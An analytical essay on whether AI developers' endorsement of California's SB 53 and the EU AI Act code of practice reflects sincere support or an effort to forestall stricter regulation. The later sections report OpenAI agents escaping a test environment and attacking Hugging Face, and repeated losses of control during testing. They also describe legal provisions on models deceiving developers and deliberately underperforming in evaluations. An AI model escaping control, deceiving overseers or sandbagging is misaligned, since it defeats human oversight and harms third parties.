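# AI Developers' Support for Binding Testing and Transparency Rules as Evidence Against the Forestalling Hypothesis

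## What the forestalling hypothesis says and what would count against it

The forestalling hypothesis is the claim that firms take on voluntary or weak duties to make stronger binding rules less likely. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them let outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, although no US federal law requires it. Since 2025 some of them have also supported binding law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California statute on safety disclosure, several companies signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for mandatory rules. Whether that support counts against the hypothesis depends on what the laws require and on what legislators might otherwise have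 passed.

### Voluntary testing and its critics

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remain unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, so that a model's refusals do not hide what it can do.

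Private evaluators also test models, usually with less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many of them use public interfaces or get early access that rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch, and that this access is always at the developer's discretion. A newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, gives evaluators close to an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first one in March 2026.

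Critics point out that companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time and that CAISI cannot delay a release, whereas several draft bills would make evaluation mandatory and let CAISI impose conditions on deployment. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* therefore called the programme "a prophylactic against oversight", in which companies offer proof of cooperation and keep the freedom to govern themselves. Critics make the same complaint about the developers' safety frameworks, their published plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), each developer defines safety, judges its own compliance and can revise the commitment alone.

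The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made an earlier version of the argument in 2023. Writing about audits for bias and similar harms, it argued that companies absorb such procedural checks as a cost of doing business while more fundamental reforms lose support. To show what the industry prefers, it cited Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing in 2022 that "it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. His testimony is among the closest statements on record to an offer of voluntary rules in place of law. Critics voiced similar suspicions about the White House accord of September 2026, in which the heads of six companies pledged internal controls and outside auditors. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted that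 the accord carries no penalties and no duty to publish audit results, and Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus's paraphrase of it: "We agree not to be regulated."

This evidence shows that the pledges are weak, but not why companies made them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) held that self-regulation would probably be insufficient alone but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs. An office that has completed 40 evaluations is better prepared to run a compulsory scheme than one that has completed none. Companies can also face considerable pressure to take part in "voluntary" testing. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic getting government approval for their newest models amid export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies.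 A company that submits to testing under those conditions may simply be doing what officials want.

### Why support for a binding law is ambiguous

The forestalling hypothesis says that firms accept voluntary duties to avoid binding ones, so a firm's support for binding rules seems to refute it. Unlike a pledge, a statute still binds a company that changes its mind. The endorsements are therefore good evidence against the narrow claim that developers want promises instead of laws.

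However, the hypothesis requires only that a lesser duty reduce demand for a greater one, and a modest statute can do that as well as a voluntary pledge can. Once a legislature has passed an AI safety law, its sponsors can claim success, opponents of a stricter bill can argue that the law already covers the matter, and attention moves elsewhere.

The American record is consistent with this reading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included duties to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed them amid industry opposition. The two laws are now mostly transparency mandates, meaning they require developers to publish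 safety plans and test results or to report incidents, but don't set a standard of safety. A testing mandate goes further and requires the developer or an outsider to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities. CSIS declined to draw the cynical conclusion. It observed that companies that endorse light rules may want flexibility to fit safety measures to their own products, which is different from wanting less safety.

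### The Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model

The standard economic account of forestalling comes from environmental policy. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (*Journal of Law and Economics*), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) asked when polluting firms would clean up voluntarily to prevent regulation. Their 1998 working paper models the problem as a three-stage game.

1. Firms choose a level of voluntary pollution control, *V*, which may be zero. The model treats this choice as binding.
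2. Consumers, who dislike pollution, observe *V* and decide whether to enter politics. Entry costs each of them a fixed amount *f*, the effort of learning about the issue and organizing, plus whatever they then spend on lobbying, *m*. If they enter, firms lobby against them, and the two efforts together determine a mandatory addition, *R*. Total control is then *Z* = *V* + *R*.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods, with costs that rise with *Z*.

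The solution runs backward. In the third stage a firm's profit falls as *Z* rises, and falls faster the higher *Z* already is. In the second stage each side lobbies until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar of benefit. Voluntary control changes both calculations: consumers gain less from each further unit of cleanup and so lobby less, while firms find each further unit more expensive and lobby harder. Write *Z*(*V*) for the total control that a political fight would produce after a voluntary step of *V*, and *U* for a consumer's well-being before political costs. Consumers stay out of politics when

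*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*Z*(*V*)) − *m* − *f*.

The left side is what consumers get by accepting the firms' offer, and the right side is what they get by fighting, which is a cleaner environment minus the cost of the fight. A larger *V* raises both sides but raises the left side faster, because voluntary control partly displaces the mandatory control that a fight would have won. The firms can therefore stop at a *V* below what regulation would have required. Consumers accept the shortfall because they save *m* and *f*, and the firms gain if the profit they keep exceeds what they would have had after fighting from *V* = 0.

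When *f* is very high, consumers would stay out in any case, so firms offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call this entry "blockaded". When *f* is low, firms may again offer nothing, because keeping consumers out may cost more than the political contest. Between these extremes, firms forestall, and they have to offer more as organizing gets cheaper. The model's central prediction is that voluntary effort responds to the threat of regulation, which the paper tests on chemical emissions.

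Two further results matter for AI. Firms that cannot coordinate forestall over a narrower range, because each would rather leave the work of keeping regulators away to the others. And consumers who accept the offer are no worse off than if they had fought, since they could have fought from a better starting point and chose not to. This second result holds only under certain conditions, including that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works at the margin. In a different model, presented in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, a high-quality firm that commits itself before the regulator sets a minimum standard induces the regulator to weaken it, and welfare falls. So showing that a company forestalled a law would not by itself show that the public lost.

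Maxwell and colleagues' model assumes that a firm cannot easily reverse its voluntary step, as with a cleaner production technology or a conservation easement sold to an environmental group. AI testing agreements fit this assumption poorly. Either OpenAI or xAI could end such an agreement next week, so a well-informed public would discount it. A weak statute fits the model better because the firm cannot withdraw it. It also removes the free-rider problem by binding every covered developer at once. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports survey experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules most when the whole industry joined, which suggests that coverage matters. On this reasoning, a company trying to forestall strict rules should often prefer a weak law to a pledge, so its endorsement of such a law may fit the hypothesis rather than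 refute it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and measure nothing. Suppose a strict AI law would cost a developer 100, and that it has a 50% chance of passing if the developer stays silent. Silence then costs 50 on average. Suppose instead that the developer endorses a weak law costing 20, that the endorsement is enough to get the weak law passed, and that the strict law would replace the weak one if it passed later. Let *p* be the chance of the strict law after the endorsement. The expected cost is

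100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*,

which is below 50 only if *p* is below 37.5%. A purely self-interested developer with no other reason to endorse would do so only if it expected the weak law to take at least 12.5 percentage points off the strict law's chances.

The answer depends on how likely the strict law is at the outset and how much the weak law would cost the developer. If the strict law started with only a 20% chance of passing, the expected cost of staying silent would be 20, and endorsing the weak law would not leave the developer better off even if it reduced that chance to zero. At a starting chance of 90%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points would be enough. A developer that already does nearly everything the weak law requires might face a cost of 2 instead of 20. From the original 50% chance, endorsement would then be worthwhile if it made the strict law about one percentage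 point less likely. Support for a law that costs a developer little is therefore hard to interpret, because a very small forestalling effect is enough to justify it.

### Five explanations for an endorsement

Environmental economists have faced this puzzle before. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon called a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", then went through the more ordinary reasons a firm might have for it. There are at least five possible explanations for a developer's support for an AI law, and they overlap.

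If the forestalling hypothesis is right, a developer should become more supportive of a weak bill when a stricter one has a real chance of passing, resist amendments that would strengthen the weak bill, and lose interest in it once the stricter bill is no longer a threat. Egorov and Harstad (2013) reached a related result in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, using a different model in which firms regulate themselves to preempt public rules when a regulator is present.

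Support is sincere when the developer thinks the law would do good. A sincere developer should support the law even when no stricter bill is in view, and should be somewhat willing to see it extended. But it may also believe that a light rule would help and a heavy one would do damage, in which case it will promote the first and oppose the second, just as a forestaller would. Sincere support and forestalling are the hardest pair to separate, and in such a case both descriptions may be true.

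A law may also burden rivals more than it burdens the company endorsing it. Unlike forestalling, this could give a developer with a large safety staff a reason to support strict rules that its competitors would struggle to meet. A law's design can limit this advantage. According to CSIS, SB 53 covers only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it can hurt a large competitor but offers little protection against start-ups.

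A developer may also endorse a bill because it already has the votes to pass. The developer gives up nothing by endorsing it then, and may gain some influence over how officials apply the law. The sign of this motive is that support comes after the outcome is clear, often after a period of silence or opposition.

Finally, a good reputation with customers, recruits and officials is worth money. De Bettignies and Robinson modelled firms that lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being "good citizens" under them. AI companies with this motive would publicly and prominently support a law that leaves them room to exceed it. Their private lobbying might be quite different.

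### Motive and effect

These explanations concern why a developer endorsed a law, which is a separate question from what the endorsement did. A company that sincerely wants a transparency mandate may, by saying so, give a governor an industry-approved alternative that makes it easy to refuse a testing mandate, even if nobody at the company intended that.

A company could also endorse a disclosure law in the hope of ending the argument, but the disclosures could restart it. In the Maxwell model, published information lowers *f*, the cost of organizing, which raises the threat that firms face. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that the federal disclosure of toxic emissions in the 1980s had this effect. An AI transparency mandate that revealed serious incidents would tend to do the same.

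The claim that a weak law blocked a strong one also assumes that the strong one could have passed, and this is often the weakest part of the forestalling argument. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models governments that turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made the stronger measure infeasible. The weak measure is then a result of the strong one's defeat, not its cause. Something similar may hold in Washington, where the administration prefers light regulation. The Next Web, which treats the testing agreements as a way to ward off legislation, conceded that this preference makes the threat of legislation less credible. If federal law was never likely, the agreements had little to forestall at that level, and any serious threat of regulation would have to come from the states or from abroad.

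### Five tests

Asking five questions about each endorsement helps to separate the explanations. One of the questions requires some legal terms. In American law, preemption means that federal law overrides state law, though economists also use the word to mean forestalling. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules.

| Test | Answer that fits forestalling | Answer that fits sincere support |
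|---|---|---|
| What duty does the law add to existing practice? | Little that the developer does not already do | Duties the developer had not taken on |
| Which stronger proposal was live? | One with a real chance, which the developer opposed | None, or one that the developer also backed |
| When did support come? | As the stronger proposal gained ground | Early, and regardless of the stronger proposal |
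| Does it seek a floor or a ceiling? | A ceiling | A floor |
| What did it cost? | A public statement | Money, allies, sales or freedom to act |

The question about added duties comes from the worked example, where a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a law that codifies existing practice. Such a law still adds a constraint, because a company that later wanted to weaken its safety framework would have to consider its legal obligations. This matters in an industry where developers have revised their commitments on their own. The timing question is also relevant to a second explanation, since late support suggests that a company has accepted a law it sees as inevitable.

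The most informative evidence is probably whether a developer supports a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A weak federal ceiling would override every stricter state law, including laws not yet written. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation of this kind, a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. But a company can also want one national rule because fifty different ones are expensive to follow, and a developer with that motive might accept a strict ceiling as readily as a weak one. So the demand for preemption has to be weighed together with the strength of the federal standard.

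How much an observer should learn from a company's answer depends on how differently sincere companies and forestallers would behave. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are sincere and 50 are forestallers, and that 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the forestallers would endorse a given weak law. That makes 45 sincere endorsers and 40 forestalling ones. An observer who knows only that a developer endorsed the law should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 45/85, or about 53%. The endorsement is very weak evidence because a forestaller would be almost as likely to give it.

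Now suppose that 70% of the 50 sincere developers, but only 20% of the 50 forestallers, would publicly defend stricter state laws against a federal ceiling. Of the 45 companies that defend the laws, 35 are sincere, so a company in that group has a 78% probability of being sincere. Of the 55 that don't, 15 are sincere, which gives a probability of 27%. These figures are invented, and the two-way split is a simplification. A developer hoping to burden its rivals might also defend strict state laws if the rivals would find them harder to meet, and allowing for that motive would lower the 78% somewhat.

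## California's SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before the signing, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by Wiener. The five tests can therefore be used to compare a mild law that a developer supported with a stricter bill that the legislature had passed.

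### What the statute requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer" under the law, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

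The main duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

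| Duty | Who owes it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before deployment or at the same time |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
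| Send the same office summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |

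SB 53 requires companies to make disclosures and follow their own plans, but it doesn't require any particular test or set a safety standard that models must meet. A company's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and the use of third-party assessors, but the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each one. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The transparency report must also state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can be none.

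The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Some accounts of the law differ, such as the United States Studies Centre's, which gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations. That figure does not appear in the enacted text. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would face no fine under that section.

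Much of what the state learns will stay confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law, and the public will get anonymized, aggregated accounts once a year from January 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other two qualifying events are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model's use of deception, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

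The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. An engineer whose job does not include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

### Anthropic's reasons

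In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it has published since 2023, and the system cards it releases with new models. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

Anthropic argued that a law was needed even if companies already do these things, because competition would lead them to cut back. Testing a model and publishing the results takes time and sometimes produces embarrassing findings, so a developer that stops gains an advantage over rivals that continue. Each company then has a reason to do less, even if all would prefer that everyone kept disclosing. A legal duty on every covered developer removes that advantage. The Maxwell model has the same free-rider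 problem, but it treats voluntary effort as a way to prevent a law rather than as something a law can sustain.

Anthropic also named three ways in which the rules should go further:

1. The 10^26 threshold was an acceptable starting point but might miss some powerful models.
2. Developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations.
3. Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

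All three requests address gaps in the enacted law. The transparency report contains only summaries of risk assessments, and the state's Department of Technology must review the thresholds every year but can only send recommendations to the Legislature. However, Anthropic did not ask for mandatory outside testing or a minimum safety standard. It also published the list four days before the Legislature's deadline, which left almost no time to act on it. The requests therefore show that the company favoured stronger rules, but it risked nothing in that session by making them.

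Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained to KQED why the company had been less enthusiastic about SB 1047. He saw "a good idea at the heart of it" but thought that requiring a fixed set of exact tests would be "too rigid" for such a fast-changing technology, and that the tests would soon be out of date. "So I would say we had mixed feelings about it," he said. His co-founder Jack Clark had called SB 1047 "a promising first step".

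The worry that tests will become obsolete is a reasonable objection to writing specific tests into a statute, which only the Legislature can amend. It is a much weaker objection to a law that requires testing and lets a regulator revise the methods. Anthropic's third request would have allowed something similar, though the company did not draw the connection.

### Opposition and the last weeks of the bill

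When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, large business and technology groups still opposed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had already weakened the bill and that the final version dropped safety and liability provisions. One of these was a requirement to use outside evaluators, which CSIS traced to earlier versions. Trade groups won substantial concessions and still opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not consider even a transparency mandate an acceptable compromise.

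No other large developer had endorsed the bill by then. OpenAI had stated its position in a letter that August, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies with concerns about SB 53. Wiener took the opposition as a sign that the legislation was "actually doing something". But some of these companies may have influenced the text. KQED's account of the September amendments links to a Politico report whose headline referred to apparent input from OpenAI and others.

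OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the three organizations that sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. According to The Decoder, the recipients said that OpenAI wanted their private communications about the legislation and was trying to intimidate them. OpenAI replied that the subpoenas were part of its litigation with Elon Musk and were meant to preserve evidence.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May. He added the transparency duties only in July, after a working group convened by Governor Newsom reported on frontier AI. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office presented the new provisions as an application of the group's "trust, but verify" approach. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed it three days later. The Assembly passed it on 12 September,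 and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### Applying the five tests

The first test is how much SB 53 adds to existing practice, and here the evidence leans toward forestalling. The Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* noted that 16 companies had committed to such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Some duties did go further. Anthropic's post cited no earlier practice of reporting incidents or internal-use risks to a state agency, and a developer now faces a fine for breaking a promise in its framework. Still, the cost to Anthropic was probably closer to the 2 in the worked example than to the 20, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of a stricter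 law would make endorsement worthwhile for a cynical company.

The second test, whether a stronger proposal was live, instead counts against forestalling. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and he would also decide on the new bill, so Anthropic's support could hardly have forestalled the stronger measure. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that third-party audits might return under California's next governor, which implies that he did not expect Newsom to accept them. The weaker SB 53 looks more like a result of SB 1047's defeat than a cause of it, much as Lyon and Maxwell's model of voluntary agreements would suggest.

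A mild California law could, however, serve as a template for other states, and New York was still weighing its RAISE Act. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, say that it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that feared stricter rules in those states might have welcomed the example, though this motive is not documented.

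California continued to pass AI laws after SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August. If SB 53 reduced the pressure on the Legislature to regulate AI, it did so for only about a year. The new bills came after an AI attack on another company in July 2026, though, so legislators may have been responding to the attack rather than to anything they learned from SB 53's disclosures.

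Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 because it expected the bill to pass anyway, or because it wanted to help the bill become law. It waited until eight months after the bill's introduction and two months after Wiener added the transparency duties, by which time the Assembly had narrowed the text. The bill was then likely to pass the Legislature, and it eventually won the Senate vote with eight votes more than the 21 it needed. But Newsom's signature was in doubt, since he had vetoed SB 1047 after it passed both houses, and KQED judged that Anthropic's support might help to persuade him. A company that only wanted credit for backing an inevitable law could have waited for him to sign.

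In its September 2025 endorsement, Anthropic said that safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that powerful AI would not wait for agreement in Washington. That December, it called for a federal transparency framework with "flexible, lightweight requirements" "to ensure consistency across the country". The word "consistency" suggests a single national rule, but Anthropic did not say in either post whether states could keep stricter laws. The endorsement therefore lacked the answer that would best distinguish companies that sincerely support regulation from those trying to forestall stricter rules.

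The last test is what Anthropic gave up by endorsing the bill. The sacrifice was mainly political, since Anthropic broke with the business and technology groups that opposed it and with the other large developers, none of which had publicly supported the bill. Anthropic lost no sales and took on little new work. Amodei also told KQED that if a profitable and fast-growing company could test and disclose in this way, "the other large companies in the space can do that as well". This fits sincere support, but it also fits a hope of burdening rivals, since equal rules require the most new work from the companies that have done least. Amodei welcomed the bill's distinction between large and small companies, and said that Anthropic did not want even to be accused of stifling competition.

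### The February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

If competition erodes safety programmes and SB 53 counteracts that, developers should find it harder to weaken those programmes once the law is in force. Anthropic provided a test case within eight weeks, when a comprehensive rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous policy had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

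Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval, and the statute sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could apparently cite its rivals' progress.

SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their frameworks but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons in time. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to halt training whenever a model crosses some threshold without certain safeguards. If it continues training in breach of that promise, it violates the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. It can legally continue if it first removes the promise and meets the publication requirement. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because every specific promise creates a possible violation.

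Even the 30-day rule may not have applied to Anthropic's rewrite. In December 2025 the company created a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". If that division holds, the rule did not cover the pledge to pause, which was in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But the rule arguably still applied, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. In either case, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

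Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", and this claim holds up, because Anthropic published its new policy openly. In September, it had warned that without the law, laboratories would face growing incentives "to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Its policy change shows that such incentives persist with the law in force, at least for safety commitments as distinct from disclosure. Whether or not Anthropic foresaw this when it endorsed the bill, the law left it free to drop its most demanding promise five months later. A testing mandate with a fixed standard would have constrained that decision, but Anthropic had called that type of rule too prescriptive.

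### Compliance and enforcement since January 2026

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework sets out tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. It also covers the company's approach to mitigation, model weight security and incident response. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

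In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach of SB 53, against OpenAI. The complaint, described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level, and the Midas Project said the company had released the model without them.

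OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous task completion. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

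To win a case, the state would have to show that OpenAI had departed from its own safety plan, but not that the model was unsafe to release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law demanded so little. He summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow it and tell the truth about it.

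A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and violated its internal policies. That last allegation resembles the breach that SB 53 penalizes, but the complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

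The available remedies offer one possible explanation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. In the lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them, so he could still use the older statutes. If the Act had displaced those statutes, a developer would have gained far more by supporting it.

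The case also shows how little SB 53 requires developers to report. The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the law keeps it confidential. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted summaries. OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and was working constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

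California appeared to have imposed no public penalties under SB 53 itself by mid-November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The office's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

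## The EU code of practice and its model evaluation duties

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, whereas companies decided how to comply with the European Union's AI Act after it had become law. The Act, adopted in 2024, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet that obligation. Signing the code could not keep the Act from passing, so the forestalling hypothesis applies only in a modified form. Companies could still lobby over what would count as compliance, and a mild code could weaken the law in practice.

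### The legal duty and the voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and do serious harm in the EU. The provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Unlike SB 53, it therefore mandates testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

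The code addresses which tests reflect the state of the art and who should run them, questions that Article 55 leaves open. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act and must show compliance by other means.

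The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. The outside experts who chaired the drafting wrote this chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

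### What signatories must test, and when

Signatories must always assess four risks, listed in the chapter's final text, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
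- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for further systemic risks, drawing on a longer list that includes threats to fundamental rights, democratic processes and critical infrastructure.

| Stage | Evaluation duty | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Lighter evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses, such as amounts of training compute | Developer |
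| Before release | Full assessment of each identified risk, with state-of-the-art evaluations | Developer and independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| After release | Monitoring, with free access for outside researchers | Developer and an "adequate number" of independent evaluators |
| When risks change materially, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Renewed assessment and updated report, unless the model is unchanged, about to be superseded or comparable to a safer one | As before release |

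The chapter sets detailed rules for test quality. Evaluators must try to draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter treats at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. Independent evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, information and time. That access would be a marked improvement on what private evaluators usually get.

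After release, signatories must also let outside evaluators test the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The developer still decides whether the results are good enough. It defines its own risk tiers, explains why they are suitable, and releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause, but as a signatory it remains committed to this rule. How strict the rule is depends on the criteria Anthropic writes, although the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can see them unredacted.

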